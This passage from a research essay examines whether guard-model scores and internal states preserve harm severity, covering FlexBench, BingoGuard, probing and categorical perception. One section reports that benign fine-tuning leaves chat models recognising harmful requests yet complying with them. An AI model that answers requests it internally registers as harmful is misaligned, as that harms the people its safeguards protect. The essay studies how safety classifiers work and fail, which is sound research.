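Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that any function that separates the two classes in the training data satisfies the loss, including one that relies on a telltale phrase. They revealed prompts to four guard models one word at a time and tracked the score. In one example, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the decision, and moving the phrase could reverse it. A score that jumps at such a phrase won't necessarily rise further as the request becomes more harmful. Their own moderator, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text, which makes it less dependent on single phrases. However, its score also measures the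 evidence for a label rather than severity.

Mild violations may still happen to score lower than severe ones, because annotators disagree about them more. If 70% of the training labels for a type of message are "unsafe", the score with the lowest loss is 0.7. This difference in scores disappears when nearly all annotators agree. For example, wishes and threats would both score near 1 if annotators always called both unsafe.

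Better calibration wouldn't make a model's confidence reflect how harmful a message is. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and likewise at every other level. Under a policy that bans all insults, a perfectly calibrated model should be just as confident in flagging an obvious insult as a bomb recipe.

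### Severity within the unsafe label

*BingoGuard* comes closest to testing whether scores keep differences in severity that labels hide. It compares the human-checked severity levels of the 988 responses in its test set with each moderator's score, the probability it gave to "unsafe". For Llama Guard 3 and another moderator, MD-Judge, the average score did not rise steadily with severity. For Llama Guard 3 and the BingoGuard moderator, the average was above 0.9 at every level.

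Those averages must cover only the responses that the moderator flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged just 10.2% of level 1 responses, and unflagged responses score below 0.5, so its average over all of level 1 couldn't exceed about 0.55. Restricting the averages to flagged responses makes the comparison more relevant here, because all the responses compared have the same label. It also biases the result, because the few level 1 responses that were flagged are presumably the most harmful-looking ones.

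*BingoGuard* also looked at 279 queries that each had several responses. The scores ranked the responses differently from the severity levels for 56 queries (20%) with Llama Guard 3, 70 (25%) with MD-Judge and 80 (29%) with the BingoGuard moderator. Random scores would get the order wrong for at least half of the queries, so the classifiers' scores evidently preserve a fair amount of order. Some of it probably comes from the boundary itself, because the labels alone put a safe-labelled response and an unsafe-labelled one in order.

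The BingoGuard moderator had the most mismatches even though it had also learned to name severity levels when asked. Its macro-F1 on that task was 78.4, compared with 54.3 for GPT-4o with five worked examples. The model can evidently grade severity fairly well, but its score for "unsafe" doesn't fully reflect that ability. The two tasks use different instructions, so these results don't prove that the model's internal state contained the severity information when it gave its safe/unsafe verdict.

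Two other studies compare scores with graded human judgements. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, sorted prompts about Southeast Asian culture into three bands of severity. The scores of Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma overlapped heavily between bands, while those of their SEA-Guard models overlapped less. But Qwen3Guard was also poor at separating safe prompts from harmful ones on this material, so the overlap may come from a lack of regional knowledge, and it is hard to attribute it to training on two labels.

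Tasawong and colleagues also report correlations between score and severity across all prompts, but such a correlation can be high even if the scores don't order prompts by severity within either label. For example, a classifier that scored the milder half of a test set 0 and the more severe half 1 would have a Spearman correlation with severity of about 0.87.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, set out to produce scores that distinguish inputs within one level. Their moderator checks images as well as text. It learned from five ordered levels and gives a score from 0 to 100, on which neighbouring levels are 25 points apart. Five people compared 600 pairs of inputs and could call a tie:

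| Difference in score | People agreed with the order | People reversed it | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 34.4% | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 19.7% | 27.8% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

The order is reliable for large differences and close to chance for the smallest. Wang and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps.

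Their levels for requests and responses also don't quite measure severity. They combine the outputs of three existing guard models, so the top level means that all three classified the input as unsafe. A mild but obvious violation can therefore get the same level as a severe one. Training on more than two levels helps only if the levels measure what the classifier is meant to learn.

### FlexBench and its three settings

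At the ACL conference in July 2026, Ding and colleagues presented the most direct test of whether one score can serve several policies. Their benchmark, FlexBench, contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses (each shown with its prompt) from existing public datasets. Each half has 1,000 items in the Benign severity tier and 250 in each of the other four tiers, Low, Moderate, High and Extreme.

The same items then get three sets of safe/unsafe labels. The strict setting counts only Benign as safe, the moderate setting also counts Low, and the loose setting counts everything up to Moderate. A moderator whose scores rise with severity should work under all three settings if the operator moves the threshold.

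For moderators that answer "safe" or "unsafe", Ding and colleagues chose a new threshold for each strictness setting, using separate validation items. They measured F1 on the unsafe class, averaged over three runs. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 83.0 in the strict setting, 75.2 in the moderate setting and 67.1 in the loose setting. FlexGuard, which they trained to score severity, got 84.0, 83.1 and 78.3. They conclude that binary moderators are brittle when the required strictness changes, even if the operator resets the threshold.

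The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a middle label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. Qwen3Guard's strict mode counts this label as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. The formula that Ding and colleagues used to turn the model's output into a score leaves out "controversial" and includes only the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe".

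The paper's appendix reports Qwen3Guard's results with its own labels. On prompts, the better of its two modes gets 82.6 in the strict setting, 71.4 in the moderate one and 66.7 in the loose one. Resetting the threshold raises these results by 0.5, 3.9 and 0.3 points. Either Qwen3Guard provides little ranking information beyond its three labels, or the formula used to compute its score failed to extract that information.

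### The changing share of unsafe items

F1 would drop from the strict setting to the loose one even if the moderator's error rates on safe and unsafe items stayed the same. The share of unsafe items drops from 50% to 37.5% to 25%, which leaves fewer unsafe items to flag correctly and more safe items to flag by mistake. For example, a moderator that flags everything has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the unsafe share, so its score drops from 66.7 to 54.5 to 40.0.

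Suppose a moderator catches 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 27% of safe ones in every setting. Its F1 would be about 83 in the strict setting and 66 in the loose one, almost exactly the drop that Qwen3Guard shows.

A rough correction is to ask how accurate each moderator would have to be to get its F1 if it made errors at the same rate on safe and unsafe items. If *h* is the share of each kind that it gets right, then

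F1 = 2*ph* / (2*ph* + 1 − *h*).

Solving this for *h* gives:

| Prompts | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share unsafe | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| F1 from flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, F1 | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard, F1 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, estimated accuracy | 83% | 80% | 80% |
| FlexGuard, estimated accuracy | 84% | 87% | 88% |

The assumption of equal error rates is convenient but probably not quite true. Under it, most of Qwen3Guard's 16-point drop disappears, while FlexGuard keeps an advantage in the looser settings. Qwen3Guard isn't always worse under loose policies, since its F1 on responses rose from 69.2 in the strict setting to 79.5 in the loose one.

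Some of the other baselines didn't get a fair test. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 66.67 on both prompts and responses in the strict setting. WildGuard's F1 on responses is 66.67 in the strict setting and 54.55 in the moderate one. A classifier that flagged everything would get the same scores. With its own labels, WildGuard scored 77.54 on responses in the moderate setting, so resetting the threshold lowered its F1 by 23 points. A search for the best threshold should have found one about as good as the default, which suggests that the procedure went wrong.

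GPT-5 received instructions instead of a threshold. For prompts, its strict and moderate instructions were identical, so only the reference labels differed between the two settings. Its F1 still went from 71.0 to 77.6.

Perfect separation at one boundary can look like sensitivity to severity. Suppose a moderator always put the boundary between Low and Moderate and gave every flagged item the same score. It would not distinguish levels of severity within either label, but its F1 would be 85.7, 100 and 80.0 in the three settings, higher than FlexGuard's in all of them. FlexGuard differs from this moderator, since its F1 in the moderate setting is only 83.1, but we can't tell from its F1 scores alone how much its success depends on ordering items within a label. Testing FlexGuard on FlexBench with one threshold for all three settings would help. If F1 hardly fell, the order of its scores would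 contribute little to its success.

### How reliable are the tiers?

A language model first proposed a category and severity tier for each item and explained its choice using a rubric. Five trained annotators then checked and corrected the suggestions, each working on a different part of the data. In a second round, they reviewed parts they hadn't seen, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. This raised the pace from about 25 items per hour to 90, or 40 seconds per item, which left little time to reconsider a plausible suggestion.

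Ding and colleagues report that the model and the humans agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. They report the same two figures for a different sample, 1,000 training items that people labelled without suggestions, so it is unclear which sample the figures describe.

Either way, agreement is modest given that half the items are Benign. In a sample with FlexBench's proportions, a model that matched people on every Benign item would produce these figures if it matched them on only 40% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmful responses. That is an extreme case, and many of the disagreements may be between neighbouring tiers, but those are the ones that matter when the boundary moves by one tier.

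### Does training on severity help?

Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard on scores instead of plain labels. A language model first scored each training item from 0 to 100 with the rubric. They then adjusted the scores to fit the original safe/unsafe labels, so that safe items fell within 0–40 and unsafe ones within 30–100. They started from Qwen3-8B, a general language model, and trained it to write out its reasoning before giving a category and a score. A final round of reinforcement learning gave it more reward the closer its score was to the target.

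The adjustment widens score differences across the original label boundary, much as the warping account of categorical perception describes. Two items that the language model scored at 50 end up at 20 and 65 if their original labels differ, but they still have equal scores if the labels match.

To see which parts of the training mattered, Ding and colleagues trained several versions and averaged their F1 over the three settings:

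| Training, starting from Qwen3-8B | Average F1 on prompts |
|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe labels only | 64.3 |
| Random scores, high for unsafe and low for safe | 64.6 |
| Rubric scores, adjusted to fit the labels | 77.9 |
| FlexGuard, with reward for the category only | 69.7 |
| FlexGuard, with reward for the category and the score | 81.8 |

(A version with unadjusted rubric scores has a reported average of 66.96 and a worst setting of 73.14. An average can't be lower than the lowest value, so at least one of these is a misprint.)

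The random scores served as a control, giving the model a continuous scale to learn but no information about severity beyond the label. They raised the average by only 0.2 points, so the improvement must come from what the scores mean rather than from having more numbers to choose from. Removing the score from the reward lowered performance by 12 points, which suggests that rewarding categories alone damages the severity scale.

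The full gain of 17.5 points is harder to attribute to severity. FlexGuard was also trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, and the two-label version was not. The two-label version was also a weak baseline, since Qwen3Guard averages 75.1 with its thresholds reset. The same rubric produced FlexGuard's training scores and the suggested tiers in FlexBench, so FlexGuard was trained on the test's own definition of severity, while the binary moderators were trained on other policies.

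### Rank correlation within one label

The missing measurement is fairly simple. It is the Spearman correlation between score and severity, calculated only on the inputs that a classifier labels unsafe at its usual threshold. Changes in the share of unsafe items can't distort it the way they distort F1, and it doesn't reward a classifier for separating safe inputs from unsafe ones.

For *n* inputs without ties, the correlation is

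ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

The scrambled classifier ranks steps 6 to 9 as 3, 1, 4 and 2, while their order of severity is 1, 2, 3 and 4. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ is 0. The graded and compressed classifiers both have a ρ of 1, because ρ depends only on the order of the scores, not on how close together they are.

A score can separate two classes moderately well yet fail almost entirely to rank the cases within one of them. In driving research, *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) tests whether safety scores can rank drives that all ended without a collision, using a proxy for the severity of the evasive manoeuvre. One rule-based score ranked a collision as riskier than a safe drive about 65% of the time, but its correlation with this proxy was only 0.007 among 6,630 collision-free cases.

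In the work series, the experimenter can calculate ρ separately for each of the 20 versions and average the results, so that differences between soup and roofs don't affect the result. With only four messages in a version, a random order would be perfect one time in 24. But if all 20 versions had four unsafe messages and the scores were random, the average would have a standard error of about 0.13, so an average of 0.5 would be unlikely to occur by chance.

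Restricting the test to flagged messages creates the selection problem that affected *BingoGuard*, since a mild message that gets flagged is probably one that the classifier scored as more harmful than most mild messages. The experimenter should repeat the calculation on all the messages from steps 6 to 9, whether or not they were flagged. Only the result for flagged messages shows what the score adds to the label, but if the two results differ greatly, selection may have weakened that result.

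The test could use FlexBench's 1,000 harmful prompts, which are already sorted into four severity tiers. Researchers could calculate ρ within each kind of harm, because a Moderate privacy violation and a Moderate threat may not be equally bad. They would also need tiers that people had assigned without seeing a model's suggestion, and a second set of human ratings to show how high ρ could reasonably be. The most informative comparison would be between two versions of one base model, one trained with two labels and the other with severity scores, using the same texts and the same kind of written reasoning. If both had a high ρ, operators could mostly solve the problem by choosing better thresholds. If only the version trained on severity did, the two-label version's score would have lost an ordering by severity that the same base model could learn to express.

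## Differences that survive inside the model

Even if a classifier's score doesn't rank threats above wishes, its internal states may still separate them. An experimenter who can read those states could run machine ABX on individual messages or compare averages, as Cacioli did in his study of how language models handle numbers. Comparing averages reveals less about single messages but is better for finding where along a series the distances between neighboring items grow.

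### Measuring the stretch

To compare averages for the work series, the experimenter runs all 180 messages through the classifier and saves one vector per message at a chosen layer, such as the vector for the last token. Averaging the 20 vectors from each step removes most of the variation due to topics such as soup or roofs and leaves one vector for each of the nine steps. The experimenter then computes the cosine distance for each of the 36 pairs of averages.

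Steps that are further apart in severity will usually have more distant vectors, boundary or no boundary. What matters is whether crossing the boundary adds distance beyond that, which a regression can estimate:

distance between *i* and *j* = *a* + *b* × |*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ| + *c* × (1 if the pair crosses the boundary, otherwise 0).

Here *s* is a step's position on the judges' scale, and *c* is the extra distance. Suppose pairs two units apart have a cosine distance of 0.10 within a category and 0.16 across the boundary. Then *c* is 0.06.

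The regression can also indicate a boundary where there is none. Cross-boundary pairs are further apart on average than within-category pairs, so if distances don't grow linearly, *c* may partly reflect that curvature. The experimenter should therefore repeat the analysis with a fake boundary where the label doesn't change.

### The jump between 9 and 10

Cacioli tested real boundaries at 10 and 100, where numbers gain a digit, and made-up ones at 15 and 150. He used the 17 numbers from 4 to 20 for the boundary at 10, and 13 numbers from 70 to 130 for the boundary at 100. Five of the six models were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. The sixth was the base version of Llama 3, which had not had that training.

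He compared two predictions of how far apart the numbers' internal states should be. The first was the difference between the numbers' logarithms, which puts 4 as far from 8 as 8 is from 16. The second added a fixed 1.0 to that difference whenever a pair crossed the boundary. He then checked how well each prediction matched the order of the actual distances. The table gives the average gain in Spearman correlation from adding the boundary term, the share of variance that crossing the boundary explained in a separate regression after log distance, and the result of asking the model how many digits a number has:

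| Model | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 | Extra variance explained | Did its answers switch near 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | 5.0% | No |
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.032 | 0.305 | 6.7% | No usable test |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | 7.9% | Yes, at 11–12 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | 14.5% | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | 17.4% | Yes, at 10 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 26.7% | No |

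The boundary term improved the fit in all six models at every layer Cacioli had chosen for the main analysis. At the pretend boundary of 15, it made the fit worse in all six, and at 150 it improved the fit only slightly, by 0.012 to 0.042.

A simpler measure gave a similar result. The distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbouring numbers, while the same ratio at 15 was close to 1.

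The fixed 1.0 is crude, though. It predicts a distance of 1.11 between 9 and 10 but only 0.81 between 4 and 9, and it places every cross-boundary pair further apart than every within-category pair, whatever the numbers. If the boundary adds only a little distance, this prediction could easily be worse than one with no boundary term. A better prediction with the term is therefore good evidence of stretching, but a worse one doesn't rule out a small amount of it.

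Cacioli attributes the warping to the format of the numbers, since 10 has more characters than 9 and, in four of the six models, more tokens. He also suggests that the effect is larger at 100 because the change in format is larger. His list of tokens doesn't fit that explanation well, because Llama 3 stores 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each, yet its two versions had the second and third largest gains at 100. A simpler explanation is that there was far more room for improvement around 100, because log distance alone fitted poorly there. Its best correlation was 0.14 to 0.44 between 70 and 130, depending on the model, compared with 0.60 to 0.93 between 4 and 20.

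Instruction tuning seems to have made little difference. The two versions of Llama 3 had similar gains at 10, and the 9-to-10 distance was 1.71 times the average in the base version and 1.57 times in the tuned one.

Only Gemma and Qwen switched their answers near 10 when asked about digits, and how sharply a model switched had no clear relation to how much its internal states stretched. Cacioli concludes that a model can have the geometry of a category without being able to report it. That may be right, but the naming task was not a fair test for every model. Mistral's answers followed the position of the options, so they are weak evidence of whether it could count digits.

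Because of the ceiling and position problems described earlier, the discrimination task could not test four of Cacioli's pre-registered predictions, including the comparison with label-predicted discrimination.

His last test was an intervention, on Llama 3 8B Instruct only. He trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state, to tell one-digit from two-digit numbers. Then he pushed the model's internal states along the probe's direction while the model decided which of two numbers was larger. At layer 5 the push changed the gap between the raw values for the two answers, typically about 8, by 0.62. It changed the gap by 0.018 at layer 16 and by 0.058 at layer 23, near where the geometry was strongest. Random pushes of equal size changed it by less than 0.01 on average at every layer he tested.

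Cacioli infers that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones that determine the model's output. Part of the drop in effect may come from the size of the push, which he tied to the size of the probe's weights. A linear probe needs smaller weights to separate groups that are further apart, so the push was probably weakest where the groups were furthest apart. The effect of random pushes also fell in the later layers, as expected if the pushes were weaker there, but it fell by much less. A model may also compare numbers without using digit count much, in which case a digit-count direction would matter little in whichever layer it was strongest.

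### Why learning a category should stretch its boundary

Digits have a built-in boundary, but a safety classifier has to learn its boundary from labels. *Categorical Perception: A Groundwork for Deep Learning* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2022) gives a reason to expect that this learning will also stretch distances.

Their argument uses Fisher information twice. Fisher information measures how much a small change in some quantity *x* changes the probabilities of what one observes.

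The first use concerns the categories themselves. Let P(*x*) be the probability that an input at position *x* belongs to the category "unsafe", and P′(*x*) the slope of that curve. With two categories, the categorical Fisher information is

F_cat(*x*) = P′(*x*)² / [P(*x*)(1 − P(*x*))].

If P is a logistic curve with slope *k*, this simplifies to *k*²P(1 − P). Suppose that the share of training labels that say "unsafe" rises along the work series with a crossover at 5.5 and a slope of 1.7:

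| Position | P(unsafe) | F_cat | Square root of F_cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.997 | 0.007 | 0.09 |

A slightly harsher message is noticeably more likely to be unsafe near 5.5, but hardly more likely near 9, because nearly all messages there are already unsafe.

F_code(*x*) measures how much the network's internal state changes with *x*, relative to the random noise in that state. It determines how well an ideal observer of the internal state could tell two nearby inputs apart. For inputs a small distance δ apart, the observer's sensitivity, d′, is δ times the square root of F_code(*x*).

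Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that, in a wide network with a little noise, imprecision in the internal state costs the classifier

½ × the average of F_cat(*x*) / F_code(*x*) over all inputs.

Noise near 5.5 can put a message in the wrong category, while the same amount of noise near 9 does no harm. A network that can't be equally sensitive everywhere therefore does best if it is most sensitive where F_cat is large. If F_code were proportional to F_cat, d′ for a small step would be about ten times as large at 5.5 as at 9.

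It would still be above zero at 9, so the theory predicts that differences within a category shrink, not that they vanish.

The simulations behaved as predicted. In the simplest, the inputs were single numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves centred on −0.5 and 0.5. After training, neighbouring inputs' internal states were farthest apart midway between the two centres. A harder simulation used a series of images that morphed a handwritten 4 into a 9 in small steps. Before training, the distances between neighbouring images' internal states were roughly constant along the series. After training, they peaked at the boundary, more strongly in the deeper of the network's two hidden layers.

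In a network that sorted cats from dogs, the distance between neighbouring images in a series running from one animal to the other depended on the layer. In the first layers, it mostly followed visible differences, such as a tongue sticking out. In the last hidden layer, neighbouring images were far apart only where the series passed from one animal to the other.

*Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) reports that when one category is more varied than the other, the stretch is greatest slightly to the side of the boundary, towards the more varied category. So if the label changes between steps 5 and 6, a peak between steps 6 and 7 need not contradict the theory. The paper also compares cosine distance with the exact Fisher information in the digit network. Along the 4-to-9 series, the two were nearly identical apart from scale. That supports using cosine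 distance, although a small network with independent noise in each unit is a much easier case than a language model.

### Wording or training?

Cacioli's results for temperatures seem at first to contradict this theory. He tested 18 temperatures from −20 to 100 °C, with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22 °C. English speakers certainly distinguish cold from hot, and models trained on their writing presumably do too. Yet adding the boundary term worsened the fit in all six models, by 0.009 to 0.069.

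But these models were trained to predict text, not to sort temperatures into hot and cold, and in text 22 degrees is warm for a swimming pool and cold for a bath. The theory predicts stretching when a network has learned to assign categories and the category depends on the quantity that varies along the series. Neither condition clearly holds for temperature.

The result is also less clear than it looks. Cacioli describes a pretend boundary at 43 °C as equally negative, but in four of the six models the boundary term caused a smaller loss at 22 °C than at 43 °C (0.009 versus 0.063 in Qwen). This difference may mean nothing, because the two tests covered different temperature ranges. But a small stretch at the hot/cold boundary could also produce it if the boundary term were too large. The regression, which estimates the size of the term from the data, would be a fairer test.

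If learning causes the stretch at a harm boundary, training on safe/unsafe labels should increase distances near where the labels change, and training on a different policy should move the stretch. If wording causes it, the stretch should appear wherever the wording changes abruptly, such as at the first mention of injury in step 7, even before any safety training.

To separate them, the experimenter can run the same continuum through the same model before and after safety training. This is often possible because developers usually build guard models from general ones. FlexGuard, for example, started as Qwen3-8B. Training can shrink or enlarge all distances at once, so the experimenter should divide each distance between neighbouring steps by the average of all eight. If the distance from step 5 to step 6 rises from 1.1 times the average before training to 1.9 times afterwards, that suggests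 the model learned the difference in safety training. If the distance from step 6 to step 7 is 1.8 times the average both times, safety training didn't cause it.

Besides wording, earlier training could also explain the stretch. A general model has been trained on a lot of text in which people treat threats and insults differently, so it may have learned something like the harm category before anyone trained it on a policy. The series of rewrites from the second section, in which wording changes but severity doesn't, would show how much distance wording alone can add. A better test would be to train two copies of the model on policies with different boundaries, say between steps 5 and 6 in one and between steps 7 and 8 in the other. The stretch should differ in position between the copies if the policy labels cause it, but stay in the same place if wording or earlier training does.

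Training might also reduce the separation. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes fine-tuning a reward model (a model that scores another model's replies during training) on a narrow set of preferences. This reduced the separation between the reward model's internal states for sound and harmful replies, whatever the preferences were about. The before-and-after comparison therefore needs a third copy of the model, fine-tuned for just as long on labels unrelated to harm.

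Cacioli's comparison of the two versions of Llama 3 is the closest existing result, but it provides little evidence about the outcome. Instruction tuning didn't involve sorting numbers by their digits, so there was little reason to expect it to change that boundary.

### Safety margins, layer by layer

Research on detecting harmful prompts has measured something close to a prompt's position relative to a harm boundary. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) ran prompts from seven safety benchmarks through nine instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families (1.2 to 70 billion parameters). They saved the internal state at the last token of each prompt, at every layer, and converted it into a numerical margin. The margin's sign shows which side of the safe/unsafe boundary the prompt is on, and its size shows how far the prompt is from the boundary.

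They computed the margin in three ways: by comparing distances to the average safe and average unsafe prompts, by comparing distances to the nearest examples of each kind, and by using a linear boundary fitted to the labels. They then summarized how each margin changes across the layers in 13 numbers and trained a simple classifier on all 39.

The average AUROC with all 39 numbers was 0.955, compared with 0.941 for the best single layer. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The 21 numbers that summarize where the margin lay gave 0.954 alone. The six that summarize how it moved from layer to layer gave 0.900 and added almost nothing to the 21. Performance therefore depended mainly on whether a prompt stayed on the unsafe side through many layers, and how far onto that side it was.

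*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) puts more emphasis on movement across layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts had almost no component along a learned "harm direction" in the first eight or so layers, but the component rose steadily through the middle layers. The two findings are compatible because, if all prompts start near zero, a prompt's position in the late layers already reflects how far it has risen.

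A margin is graded, but Sim and Park's data can't show whether a larger one means more severe harm, because their labels were only "safe" and "unsafe", a limitation they acknowledge. Like a score, the margin might rise with how obvious a violation is instead of how severe it is. An experimenter could test this by calculating the rank correlation between margin and severity for steps 6 to 9 of the work series, as with scores.

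The choice of margin would probably affect the answer. Sim and Park also trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The fitted linear boundary was by far the best at separating the training prompts, but it kept only 43% of that separation on average on the new benchmark. On the three hardest benchmarks it kept 31%, while the margin based on class averages kept about 95%. A graded series written by hand is unlike the training prompts, so the class averages look like the safer choice.

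### Information that the verdict ignores

Even if the margins rise with severity, or machine ABX on internal states separates wishes from threats almost perfectly, the classifier's verdict may still not depend on the difference.

A classifier can give two texts the same score even when its final internal state differs between them. A typical classifier computes *d*, the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", as a weighted sum of the numbers in that state. Suppose the state has only two numbers, with weights of 1 and 0, and that a wish has the state (3, 0) and a threat has the state (3, 5). Both have a *d* of 3 and a score of 0.95 because the second number has no weight, but a probe that reads that number can always distinguish them. Real states have thousands of numbers, and any difference at right angles to the weight vector has no effect on the score.

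*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes one task in which a language model had to pick a value from several candidates. In the trials that the model got wrong, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

The clearest evidence about harm comes from refusals. Fine-tuning a chatbot on ordinary, harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or still can but complies anyway. They trained linear probes on eight chat models and applied the frozen probes to 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of those versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

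At the last token of the request, the frozen probes had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, while the other versions kept 87%. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

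A model can carry a nearly perfect signal that a request is harmful and still answer the request. An experimenter who probed only at the end of the request would have greatly overestimated how much the signal affects the model's behaviour.

The near-perfect scores come partly from the test material, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other collections, the probes' AUROC in the original models was between 0.83 and 0.96, and it was lower still on harmless requests written to look harmful. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change before the answer causes the weaker refusals. They tested harmful requests against harmless ones, so their results don't show whether differences in the degree of harm survive in the same way.

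To find out whether a model uses some information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a probe that uses the internal states of Gemma 2 9B to predict whether a statement is true. They split those states into thousands of features and ranked the features twice, by how strongly the probe reads them and by how sensitive the model's true/false answer is to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

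Removing 16 features from the overlap changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed it for 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed it for 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the first two figures were about 12% and about 8.5%. The features that the probe relies on therefore have some effect on the model's answers, but they are a poor guide to what the model relies on.

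Interventions can also mislead when they have no effect. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied models of six sizes at eight points in their training. A linear probe could read the target information almost perfectly from the first point onward, but pushing the internal state along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training point. This is good evidence that a direction can be used to read information without steering the output. It doesn't establish that the models never used the information, because they could have used it through other directions or layers.

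For the work series, the experimenter could take the average difference between the internal states at steps 7 and 9, add it to the state of a single wish, and let the classifier finish its computation. If the score moves towards the scores of threats, and adding random vectors of the same length doesn't move it, the classifier makes some use of the difference. This only works if the two steps have different scores. If both score 0.98, the score can't move much, and the experimenter should look at *d* instead.

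If *d* doesn't change either, even though ABX separates the two steps at that layer, the difference is present there but has no effect by this route. An operator who wants to sort blocked messages by severity could then train a new output to detect it. The experimenter would have to test that output on settings and wordings that weren't in its training data, because it could otherwise score perfectly just by detecting the words for injury.

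## What the method misses when a boundary is learned from labels

Speech researchers can test a dozen English speakers and expect others to hear the boundary between /b/ and /p/ in roughly the same place, because they share a language and human hearing. There is much less reason to expect one safety classifier's boundary to hold for another classifier, or even for its own next version.

### Hearing and learning in speech boundaries

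Learning affects how well people discriminate speech sounds. *Discriminability Along the Voicing Continuum*, by Abramson and Lisker, tested how well speakers of English, Thai and Spanish could tell apart 31 syllables from the pair's cross-language naming experiment. Listeners heard three syllables, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. English speakers' accuracy had one large peak, at the boundary between their two categories, while Thai speakers' accuracy had two, near −20 and +40 milliseconds, where their three categories meet. One Thai listener had boundaries at −10 and +45 and another at −35 and +30, and the peaks largely followed these differences. Abramson and Lisker concluded that discrimination is "basically determined by specific language experience".

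Their data don't fit that pattern perfectly. English and Thai speakers also had a small peak at very long voice onset times, where neither language has a boundary. The six Spanish speakers often failed to tell apart syllables they had consistently named differently, which the researchers blamed on their own poor explanation of the task. Listeners could also have produced the peaks by silently naming the syllables.

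Kuhl (1989), in *On Babies, Birds, Modules, and Mechanisms*, describes a 1975 study by Miyawaki and others that used a series of sounds from /ra/ to /la/. American adults had the usual discrimination peak at the boundary. Japanese adults, whose language doesn't use this difference to tell words apart, were close to chance throughout the series. Training can also create a peak. Goldstone and Hendrickson report that English speakers developed one after practising a contrast from another language, and that expert musicians have one for differences in pitch while novices don't.

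But learning a language can't be the whole explanation, because animals put some of the boundaries in the same places. Kuhl and Miller trained chinchillas to respond differently to a /da/ with a voice onset time of 0 milliseconds and a /ta/ with one of 80. They then tested the sounds in between and treated every response as correct, so the animals got no hint about where the boundary should be. They later did the same with two other pairs of consonants. Kuhl gives these boundaries, in milliseconds:

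| Series | Humans | Chinchillas |
|---|---|---|
| /ba/ to /pa/ | 26.8 | 23.3 |
| /da/ to /ta/ | 35.2 | 33.3 |
| /ga/ to /ka/ | 42.3 | 42.5 |

None of the differences between species was statistically significant, but there were too few chinchillas to detect a small one. Comparing the rows is more informative. The training sounds were at 0 and 80 milliseconds in every series, so an animal that put its boundary midway between them would have put it at 40 in all three. The chinchillas' boundaries were up to 19 milliseconds apart and in the same order as people's, so they must have depended on how the animals heard the sounds.

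Discrimination tests gave a similar result. Kuhl and Padden (1982), in *Enhanced discriminability at the phonetic boundaries for the voicing feature in macaques*, tested three monkeys on pairs of syllables that differed by 20 milliseconds in voice onset time. In all three series, each monkey did best on the pair that crossed the human boundary, though nobody had trained it to label the sounds. Kuhl concludes from the animal studies that these effects don't require special mechanisms for speech, though people may still have them.

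Speech boundaries therefore seem to depend on both hearing, which makes some differences easier to notice, and experience with a language, which strengthens, weakens or moves the resulting boundaries.

### How training data move a harm boundary

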